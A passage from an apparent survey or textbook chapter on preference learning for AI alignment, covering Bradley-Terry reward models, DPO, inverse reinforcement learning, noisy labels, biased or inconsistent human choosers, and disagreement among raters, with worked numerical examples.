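which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability with β set to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward. Since only differences enter the formula, adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of 3 for one prompt is not comparable with a reward of 3 for another.

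Each example pulls the model toward the recorded answer with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gives that answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the pull fades once this probability is high. The pull is strongest when the probability is low, so a misclick on an easy pair has more effect than one on a close pair.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits a Bradley-Terry model directly to the language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026, *PLC-DPO*). The reward for a response is proportional to the logarithm of how many times more likely the tuned model is to produce it than the original model.

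Both approaches remain in use. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, call RLHF the predominant way of aligning language models with human preferences and name GPT-6 and Claude 5 among the models that rely on it. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines ordinary reward models, which return only a number, with models that write out their evaluation. Bradley-Terry scores also help train coding agents. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a program compares an agent's attempts in pairs and fits a score to each. Because the comparisons are made in rounds, as in a chess tournament, eight attempts need 20 comparisons instead of 28.

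### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Many choices are made in sequence rather than as comparisons. A commuter cycling to work, for example, makes a series of turns, and each turn affects which choices come next. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from such behaviour. In Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 version, the program is given the possible states, the actions and their effects, and looks for reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. If d(s, a) measures how often the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, usually with later steps counting for less, then a reward function *r* explains the behaviour when no other possible behaviour has a higher total Σ r(s, a)·d(s, a).

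Too many reward functions pass this test. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. More sensible candidates are also hard to tell apart, since the cyclist may like water, dislike traffic or just want the shortest route. But if the cyclist takes a slightly longer route on some days, a reward for short journeys fails the test.

Probabilistic versions of inverse reinforcement learning allow for occasional detours. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, the analyst gives each reward function a prior probability. The analyst also assumes that the agent takes an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the agent can expect after that action if it then behaves optimally. Using Bayes' rule, the analyst combines the prior with the probability of the observed actions to get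 an updated probability for each reward function. Some ambiguity remains, but the analyst can see how much.

A year later, Brian Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle of maximum entropy. They looked for a probability distribution over whole trajectories, such as complete routes, that matches the agent's behaviour on average in features like distance or number of turns. Many distributions do, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes the least beyond those averages. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is the Boltzmann model

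P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × total reward of the trajectory).

This is Luce's rule with routes as the alternatives. If a cyclist loses one unit of reward per minute, β is 0.5, and three routes take 10, 12 and 20 minutes, the cyclist will take them on about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent of days. Taking the 20-minute route is therefore a rare lapse, and it no longer refutes the assumption that the cyclist prefers shorter routes.

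The entropy-based model is still the standard setting for research on what demonstrations can reveal. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reduce the ambiguity by changing the environment. To learn why the cyclist takes the canal path, for example, an observer could watch what the cyclist does when it is closed. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward. The paper's program first tries each available environment, then collects demonstrations where they should be most informative. It learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The main analysis assumes that the expert's β is known. A wrong value leaves an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimum.

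### Training on unreliable labels

Logistic noise makes mistakes rare when one option is much better. A misclick is just as likely on an easy question as on a hard one, so researchers often add a second kind of noise in which each recorded answer, or label, flips with a fixed probability ε. The chance of recording A over B is then

ε + (1 − 2ε) × P(A over B).

If the flip probability ε is below one half, the observed probability of choosing A over B is above one half exactly when P(A over B) is. Random flips therefore make preferences look weaker without reversing them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates flips that do not depend on the options' features, with normally distributed features. In these simulations, ordinary DPO recovers the relative weights of the features without bias. Under these conditions, methods designed for noisy labels can improve only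 the overall scale of the weights and the calibration of the probabilities.

Experiments suggest that reward models tolerate a good deal of such noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model averaged 0.843 on the benchmark RewardBench after training on the original labels and 0.757 after training with half of the labels replaced at random. With all of the labels random, it scored 0.532, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

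Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide perhaps the best evidence for this approach. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for true human preferences. It supplied up to 300,000 comparisons between responses to 1,000 prompts, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then measured how much the true reward rose when they selected responses with the smaller models. The gain grew roughly as

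√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the selection may move from the original model's responses. The same law held when they drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6 per cent of them. They also proved that, when each response is scored by the share of comparisons it wins, the loss from choosing a response that only seemed best tends to zero as comparisons accumulate.

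More data can therefore make up for a lot of noise, but the amount needed is large. When data are the limiting factor, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the gain by only about 40 per cent. The experiment also drew its noise from the Bradley-Terry model, so it assumed the account of inconsistency that is in dispute.

If the flip rate is known, the correction is simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO:

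loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded answer − ε × loss for the opposite answer] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss on the correct labels. With a flip rate of 10 per cent, the formula multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss on the opposite label. At 50 per cent, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero. The overview in *PORT* (2026) lists other variants of DPO that soften every label, discard suspicious pairs or give them less weight.

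In practice, nobody knows the flip rate. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched five public datasets for suspicious labels with Cleanlab, a program that checks labels against a model's predictions. It flagged 1.4 per cent of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP. These are not error rates, because Cleanlab can also flag a correct label when the model's prediction is poor. The paper's proposed remedy, SelectiveRM, compares each label with the labels on similar texts and leaves out the labels that fit worst. With artificially flipped labels, it reduced the mean squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.089 to 0.057.

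The flip rate probably also varies from one label to the next. People rarely disagree about a response that ignores a clear instruction, but often disagree about two reasonable ones. CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published later in the year, estimates a separate error rate for each label with the help of a few labels known to be correct. To test it, they kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, with a probability that depended on the response. The table shows R², the share of variation in the clean test labels that each reward model explained:

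| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all labels | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best existing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A negative value means the reward model predicts worse than guessing the average every time. The better reward models also produced safer language models. After tuning, Qwen3-8B's safety score on the HarmBench benchmark was 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 without correction. Both CleanRM and SelectiveRM work with ratings of single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave extending them to comparisons for future work.

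PLC-DPO works with comparisons, and Cho and colleagues treat each recorded preference as possibly correct, flipped or a tie. Training starts with ordinary DPO. Later, the program compares each label with the current preferences of the model being trained. It reinforces labels that match, reverses those that clearly conflict, and discourages a strong preference where the evidence is weak, mixing these three responses in proportion to their estimated plausibility. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the resulting models won 60.5 per cent of comparisons against models trained with ordinary DPO, compared with 55.5 per cent for the next-best method. The results were uneven, with the smallest model winning 66.9 per cent on one benchmark but only 42.5 per cent on another.

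PLC-DPO uses the half-trained model to judge its own training data, so an unusual but sincere preference can look like a flipped label. Cho and colleagues tested for this self-confirmation and found the sorting of labels stable. But it can also be unclear which label is correct. In an example from Pan and colleagues, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. They count the practical one as the true preference and a vote for sympathy as noise, although the voter may want something different from a response.

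### Errors that point the same way

Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. Suppose flat A is worth 0.1 more than flat B to a buyer whose β is 10. The buyer should choose A 73 per cent of the time. But all the viewings take place at noon, when B is much sunnier than usual, which adds 0.3 to its apparent value. The buyer now chooses A only 12 per cent of the time, and fitting the model to these choices gives B a value 0.2 higher than A's. With a thousand comparisons, the standard error of that 12 per cent is about one percentage point, so the analyst becomes very sure, wrongly, that the buyer values B more.

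Similar errors occur in the data for language models. Cho and colleagues mention judges who are swayed by a response's length or confident wording, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to value both. Methods that look for odd labels help little when the error is widespread. SelectiveRM assumes that correct labels agree better with the labels on similar texts than incorrect ones do. The paper acknowledges that systematic noise can break this assumption.

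Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make the same objection to learning from behaviour. Methods that maximise likelihood tend to give a high reward to whatever people do often, whether or not it is good for them. They propose setting a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum, then keeping every reward function consistent with all the limits, as robust ordinal regression does with value functions. They construct cases in which their method identifies the right reward almost exactly, while a maximum entropy method and a Bradley-Terry method both infer a wrong one. However, someone has to supply the limits, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

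One reply is that the noise model was never meant to describe how people think. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls it "deliberately minimal" and a local approximation to a complex process. The model needs no list of biases, it can be fitted to millions of comparisons, and replacing the logistic curve with a normal one makes little difference. It can also predict well when the errors stay the same. If viewings are always at noon, a model whose fitted values include the effect of noon sunlight will predict the buyer's next choice better than one based only on the buyer's real values.

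This is a good defence of the model as a forecasting tool. A letting agent who wants to know which flat a visitor will choose after a noon viewing has no reason to remove the error. The defence is much weaker if the visitor asks which flat they would be happier living in, because the analyst must then subtract the 0.3 that the sunlight added. That requires knowing how the noon sun misleads people, and a random noise term does not contain that information.

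## Inconsistency as the trace of biases and false beliefs

People's mistakes often follow patterns, such as giving in to nearby temptations or acting on false beliefs. An analyst who knows the pattern can use the mistakes as evidence of the person's preferences, and can sometimes infer a preference that most of the person's choices contradict.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. As with the noon viewings, a random noise model would predict the next choice well but get the person's values wrong. A program that used this model to help the smoker might recommend cheaper cigarettes. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) describes the same danger for people whose decisions mix quick habits with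 slow deliberation. A program that assumes they are rational can infer the wrong goals and suggest interventions that leave them worse off.

### Temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues keep the Boltzmann choice model but change how the agent values future rewards. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward delayed by *d* counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the agent prefers $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, the agent takes the $100 instead. Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal, because each day of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion.

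In state *s*, the agent chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(α · EU), where α plays the part of β in the noise model and EU is the expected utility

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The agent always acts with *d* = 0. A naive agent predicts a′ with a delay of *d* + 1, as if its future self would weigh the options just as it does now. A sophisticated agent predicts a′ with a delay of 0, so it foresees its own impatience.

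In the paper's main example, Alice and Beth are looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. The first branch is slightly closer to where they start, and the second is on the direct route to the cafe. Alice walks past the turning to the first branch, heads for the cafe, and then stops at the second branch. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donuts and eats at the cafe.

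Some invented numbers show how both walks can come from the same preferences. Let a donut be worth 4, the cafe 10, and *k* be 1 per minute:

| Option | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second branch |
|---|---|---|
| First branch, 2 minutes away | 4/3 = 1.33 | |
| Second branch, 3 minutes away | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/1 = 4.00 |
| Cafe by the direct route, 5 minutes | 10/6 = 1.67 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
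| Cafe by the detour, 6 minutes | 10/7 = 1.43 | |

Alice is naive. She sets out for the cafe because it has the highest value, 1.67, but at the door the donut is worth more to her. Beth is sophisticated and knows that the direct route will end in a donut worth only 1.00 to her now, so her best realistic option is the detour.

A consistent planner would not have taken Alice's route. She would have gone to the first branch, which was nearer, if she wanted a donut, or kept walking if she wanted the cafe. If Alice is a naive discounter with *k* = 1, the cafe must be worth more than 8, or she would have gone to the first branch, and less than 12, or she would have resisted the second. With *k* = 3, the range widens to about 9 to 28. For any value of *k* to explain the walk, the cafe must be worth more than 6, which is one and a half times the value of the donut she ate. The analyst can therefore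 learn which lunch a naive Alice prefers without knowing how impatient she is.

### False beliefs

Beth's detour has another possible explanation. Suppose it passes a noodle shop that is closed today. Beth may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues have the agent assign a probability to each fact it is unsure of and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it walks.

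The analyst then has five unknowns: the agent's utilities, its beliefs, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount rate *k* and the noise parameter α. The program uses a grid of values for the continuous unknowns and applies Bayes' rule to every combination. The prior for each unknown is uniform over a limited range.

The result is a joint distribution, which shows how the conclusions depend on each other. Beth's route suggests that she likes noodles if she was fairly sure the noodle shop was open, but it provides no evidence about noodles if she knew the shop was closed. A single best estimate of how much she likes noodles would hide this.

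The same reasoning could also explain why the decision maker accepted flat T (2, 2, 2) but rejected W (3, 2, 2). Suppose they had heard about a bus depot beside W but didn't know that it had closed. They would have judged W as if it scored (1, 2, 2), which is worse than T, so the two judgments do not conflict. In a 2015 thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, Evans distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones. Here the analyst should tell the decision maker that the depot has closed and then recommend W, rather than delete the judgment or leave W's class open.

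### Two donuts and one vegetarian lunch

In the paper's best-known result, an agent eats at a donut chain store twice and at the vegetarian cafe once, taking Beth's detour to reach the cafe. Someone who prefers donuts has little reason to take that detour, while a sophisticated discounter who prefers the cafe might well take it, and might still eat donuts whenever no good route avoids them. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 ± 0.05 that the agent prefers the cafe, even though it ate donuts more often. A version of the model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

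A probability of 0.59 is close to a coin toss, and it depends on how much noise the analyst expected beforehand. If very noisy agents are common, a donut lover could easily have gone to the cafe by chance. The probability rises as Evans and colleagues lower the prior probability of high noise. Suppose, for illustration, that very noisy agents account for all of the remaining 0.41 and none of the 0.59. Halving the prior odds of high noise would then raise the probability of a preference for the cafe from 0.59 to 0.74, although the agent made the same three choices.

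The analyst therefore needs a sensible prior for noise, and three lunches are too few to provide one. Repeated choices would help, as with the flats, because an agent that takes the detour every time is unlikely to be wandering at random.

### How people explain the same walks

The agent is imaginary, so there is no record of its true preferences to check these inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model with human judges, reasoning that people have a lot of practice working out what others want in everyday situations.

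In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. They rated four explanations, taken from the most frequent answers in a pilot study, on a scale from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth. Wanting variety or simply liking donuts or long walks got lower ratings.

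The second experiment removed the earlier walks and the assurance about accurate information. The two donut branches could now differ in quality, and the noodle shop was closed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. False beliefs and plain preferences now ranked above temptation, both in the model and in people's answers. Many people wrote that Alice did not know about the nearer branch, or liked the second one better. Temptation ranked lower in the model because it explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, as in the numerical example. The three leading explanations were the same in the model and in people's answers, but a few people gave reasons that the model could not represent.

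In the third experiment, 50 people saw the two donut lunches and the cafe lunch, and 54 per cent judged that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 0.59, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points, while a simple share of 50 answers would normally have a margin of about 14. Both margins include an even split. The 54 per cent is also a share of people, while the model's 0.59 is a probability. If every person had been 59 per cent sure that the agent preferred the cafe, all 50 would have given that answer, and the share would have been 100 per cent.

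The first two experiments are more convincing. They show that people readily explain odd behaviour by temptation or ignorance, but not that these explanations are right, since the model may rest on the same mistaken ideas about temptation that the judges hold. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority.

### People who are still learning what they like

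Someone new to films may watch comedies, documentaries and thrillers before discovering that they like thrillers most. Their early choices are poor evidence of what they enjoy because they lack experience, which they gain over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

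What an observer can infer from a person's choices depends on how the person learns. One assumption is that the learner has "no regret", meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then guess that the learner's latest choice is the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's.

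But the observer cannot learn how good the other options are. The proof uses the example of a viewer who watches only thrillers. This viewer has no regret whether they enjoy only thrillers or enjoy all films equally. Because the behaviour is the same in both cases, any method must be badly wrong about the rewards in at least one of them, however long the viewer is observed.

The observer can do better with a learner who follows the Boltzmann choice model and whose estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. Such a learner sometimes picks inferior options, so the observer can count the choices and calculate the difference in reward between options *a* and *b* as

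(1/β) × log(number of times *a* was chosen / number of times *b* was chosen).

With β = 1, 60 thrillers and 30 comedies give a difference of 0.69. The learner's early experiments distort the counts, but they matter less as choices accumulate. If the learner's total error after *T* choices grows like √T, the observer's grows roughly like √(T log T), so the observer's average error tends to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for choices made in sequence, where each choice affects the next situation.

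The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it holds only once the person has tried every option. It also assumes the person eventually learns the truth. The smoker who never manages to quit falls outside both models, because the loss from smoking is as large on the thousandth day as on the first. An observer who assumed no regret would guess from the smoker's latest choice that smoking was best.

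### Can a list of biases explain anything?

Alice's single walk has at least four possible explanations: temptation, ignorance of the nearer branch, a preference for the second branch's donuts, and noise. Considering more biases would add more explanations. Critics can fairly object that an analyst with enough biases to choose from can explain any behaviour and attribute any preference to the person. Choosing one bias in advance is no safer, because, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns, the results can be arbitrarily bad if that choice is wrong.

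The reply is that the explanations make different predictions once the situation changes. The analyst could tell Alice about the nearer branch, or ask her to make a binding choice of lunch before she sets out:

| Explanation | After hearing about the nearer branch | Binding choice at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Stops at the second branch again | Cafe |
| Did not know about the first branch | Goes to the first branch | Second branch |
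| Prefers the second branch's donuts | Goes to the second branch | Second branch |
| Noise | No stable pattern | No stable pattern |

Sophisticated discounters give even clearer evidence of their bias, because they may pay to limit their own options. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare explains that an exponential discounter would never do this, since it could leave them worse off but not better off. A smoker who asks a friend to lock up the cigarettes therefore gives evidence of time-inconsistent preferences that a year of smoking alone could not.

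Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, test whether biases leave strong enough traces in behaviour to be measured. In their model, a driver notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others were not there. Drivers tend to notice what matters for the plan, but habit also plays a part, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice. The method recovered the habits concerning ice and traffic cones well from 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers. It did worse with parked cars. The penalty for hitting one is so large that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually noticed them, so the bias rarely changed their behaviour and was hard to measure.

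Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain a driver who overlooks ice with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which had to treat driving on ice as something the driver liked. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the best-fitting model crossed mostly the first and sometimes failed to reach the destination. A false preference could not imitate the bias here. However, the fitted reward could include only a bonus for ice, and a more flexible one might have come closer. Banerjee and colleagues also assumed that they knew the driver's real goals, which someone inferring preferences does not know.

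In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate preferences and decision flaws together. They had three language models play games in which private gain conflicts with the other player's interests and the environment, and gave them written personas describing what to care about. They then fitted weights for these concerns along with five parameters for flawed decisions, including short-sighted planning, repetition of the previous move and random lapses. The fitted model predicted unseen choices better than versions that fixed the preferences at the persona's or assumed nearly perfect planning, which suggests that it was not too flexible to generalize. Applied unchanged to a different game, it usually predicted the chosen move at least as well as an ideal planner with the persona's priorities.

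Good prediction answers the objection that the method can explain anything, but it does not show that the method separates preferences from flaws correctly. Personas told to care only about the environment received an average environmental weight of 0.98 in one game and 0.42 in another. Either their priorities changed with the game or the model's inferences from some of their behaviour were wrong. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and flaws together does not establish a unique division between them, and any division needs assumptions that cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

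One of these assumptions is partly a value judgment. Evans and colleagues treat the utilities before discounting as what the agent really prefers, so they favour the lunch plan someone makes at home over the choice the same person makes at the donut shop. Most smokers who want to quit would probably agree. But someone who plans a strict diet every morning and enjoys dinner every evening may think the morning plans are the mistake. More observations of the same behaviour won't settle whether the plan or the later choice reflects what the person really prefers.

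### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

If the analyst does know the bias, it can help reveal preferences. Suppose Alice does not mind walking. If she does not discount, she goes to the cafe whenever it is worth more than the donut's 4, whether its value is 5 or 50. If she is naive and discounts with *k* = 1, she goes to the first branch when the cafe is worth less than 8, stops at the second when it is worth between 8 and 12, and reaches the cafe when it is worth more. Her choice is then better evidence of how strongly she prefers the cafe than it would be without the bias.

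Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some situations rational behaviour is the same for every possible reward, and so reveals nothing about it, while a particular irrational way of planning reveals the reward completely. They prove the same for Boltzmann choice, where how much noise affects a choice depends on what is at stake. In simulations with small random environments, seven of eight kinds of irrationality were, at some strength, more informative than rational choice, provided that the observer knew the kind and the strength.

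Their driving example has four possible rewards, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges into the same gap whichever reward they have, so the observer typically gives the true reward a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, so the observer typically gives the true reward a probability of about 50 per cent.

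The advantage disappears if the observer misunderstands the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, the inferences were sometimes worse than keeping the prior. A rough idea of the bias was often enough to avoid this. An observer who knew that someone was short-sighted, but was wrong about the degree or even the form of short-sightedness, still did better than one who assumed noise. All the people in these tests were simulated, because nobody knows a real person's true reward and so the inferences couldn't be checked against it.

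## Inconsistency as disagreement between people or circumstances

Suppose that a couple gave the conflicting answers about the eight flats. One partner wants light and put R over S, while the other wants quiet and put P over Q. Each has an ordinary additive value function, and the ranking is impossible to model only because it combines their answers. The sorting conflict also disappears if the partners have different cut-offs. No single cut-off is consistent with accepting T and rejecting W, but if the first partner is easy to please and the second is strict, the first accepted T and would have accepted W, while the second rejected W and would have rejected T.

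Large collections of examples usually come from many people. Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that decision aiding mostly deals with one person or a few identified stakeholders, whereas preference learning typically fits a model to a whole population, aiming for good performance "on average". An analyst who treats differences in taste as error may discard the minority's answers. Treating those differences as bias means correcting people who made no mistake.

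Circumstances can have the same effect within one person. If the analyst deletes closeness to work from the table of flats, R and Q have identical scores (1 for quiet, 3 for light), and so do S and P (3 for quiet, 1 for light). The decision maker now seems to have reversed a preference between the same two flats, although they may want light near work and quiet elsewhere. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. The term covers anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the model, such as who answered, on which day, or with what instructions.

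### What an even split can mean

Suppose 100 people compare a quiet flat, (3, 1, 2), with a light one, (1, 3, 2). Fifty choose each, and nobody records who chose what. Half of them could want quiet and half light, everyone could be wavering between the two, or people with no preference could have ticked a box at random because the form required an answer. In all three cases, each answer has a probability of 0.5. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many answers the analyst collects.

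Asking each person twice and allowing "no preference" as an answer would separate them:

| Source of the even split | Same person gives two different answers | Answers "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly want quiet, half light | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

Two different people disagree half the time in all three rows. Saravanan and colleagues show that this rate, minus the rate at which people disagree with themselves, equals τ/2, where τ is the variance of people's average answers when one option counts as +1 and the other as −1. If half the people choose quiet nine times out of ten and the other half choose light nine times out of ten, the two rates are 50 and 18 per cent. The difference is 0.32, so τ is 0.64.

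However, someone who wavers but repeats their first answer from memory will appear to have a firm preference. Waiting a few months before asking again makes this less likely, but the person's circumstances may change in the meantime, and then a preference that depends on those circumstances will look like wavering.

One answer from each person to two different questions is also informative, and leaves nothing to remember:

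| Type of people | Choose R over S | Choose P over Q | Choose both R and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between light and quiet | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Half firmly want light, half quiet | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone wants light near work and quiet elsewhere | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An analyst who no longer knows which answers belong together loses the last column, and the first two rows become identical.

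When answers are anonymous, the assumed form of the model can sometimes show which ones came from the same person. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* considers two people who both answer every question, and an analyst who sees both answers without knowing whose is whose. If the answers contain no noise and the analyst knows the breakpoints of the curves, the paper's procedure recovers both value functions. For the flats, additivity implies that whoever chose R over S also chose Q over P. But real raters make mistakes, and the analyst rarely knows that there are exactly two kinds of people.

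Mixture models allow for noise. The analyst starts with a rough guess at each group's values and calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group, given their answers. The analyst then refits each group's values, weighting people's answers by these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and members give their group's typical answer 80 per cent of the time. Someone who gives two answers in favour of light then has a 94 per cent chance of belonging to the light group. Someone who chooses R and P has a 50 per cent chance of belonging to each group, even if they have a settled preference for light near work and quiet elsewhere. Such a person would appear to fit both groups poorly, when they really belong to a third.

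The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that infer hidden groups in this way and train a language model for each. It also cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues showing that comparisons of two responses may not be enough to tell the groups apart, which is a reason to collect richer answers, such as comparisons of three. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) uses rankings and ratings together to estimate the number of groups and the level of consensus within each, so the number need not be fixed in advance.

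### One model for everyone

Most reward models don't divide people into groups. They give each response a single value, fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula to everyone's comparisons at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted values rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning against the others.

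As an invented example, let 60 people care mostly about light. Another 40 care so much about quiet that even a middling score for quiet is worth more to them than a top score for light. They all choose without error among three flats:

| Flat (quiet, light, closeness) | Wins against the light flat | Wins against the quiet flat | Wins against the middling flat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light flat (1, 3, 2) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
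| Quiet flat (3, 1, 2) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Middling flat (2, 1, 2) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model ranks the quiet flat first and predicts that 58 per cent of people will choose it over the light one, when only 40 per cent do. Without the middling flat, the light flat would win 60 to 40. The ranking therefore depends on a flat that the quiet flat dominates and that is nobody's first choice.

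The ranking depends on which comparisons the analyst collects, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) estimated values from answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions and calculated the Borda ranking for each question. Sampling some answer options more often than others could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

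The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 people who favour light claimed to prefer the middling flat to the quiet one, the quiet flat's average would fall to 40 per cent and the light flat would come first.

Comparisons also don't show how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent are well off and lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but 80 per cent of comparisons favour the answer that omits the grant, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons.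 Shirali and colleagues extend this result to noisy choices from anonymous people.

If hidden context only adds random noise with the same distribution to every alternative, the fitted ranking normally matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when an alternative is much better for some people than for others, or on some days than on others.

### Learning a spread of values

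Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each alternative a range of values. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each alternative, and the probability of choosing *a* over *b* is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's formula with a separate spread for each alternative. A flat that half of people love and half can't stand will win about half its comparisons against good and bad flats alike. No single value can produce that pattern, but a wide spread can.

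They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged which response was more heliful and others which was less harmful. The models were not given the instruction each rater had received. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% for one trained on both. The lower share for the model trained on both revealed the conflict between the two instructions.

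Using the spread can also make a model more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher 25 per cent of the time. A distributional model that used a value near the bottom of each response's range of scores did so 13 per cent of the time. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model. A wide spread shows that answers vary, but not whether people disagree with each other or waver, because the model learns from the same anonymous comparisons, which cannot separate the two.

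### How often raters disagree

Raters of language model responses disagree often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several raters per pair of responses. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found opposing preferences in 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and looked for causes, often finding more than one:

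| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

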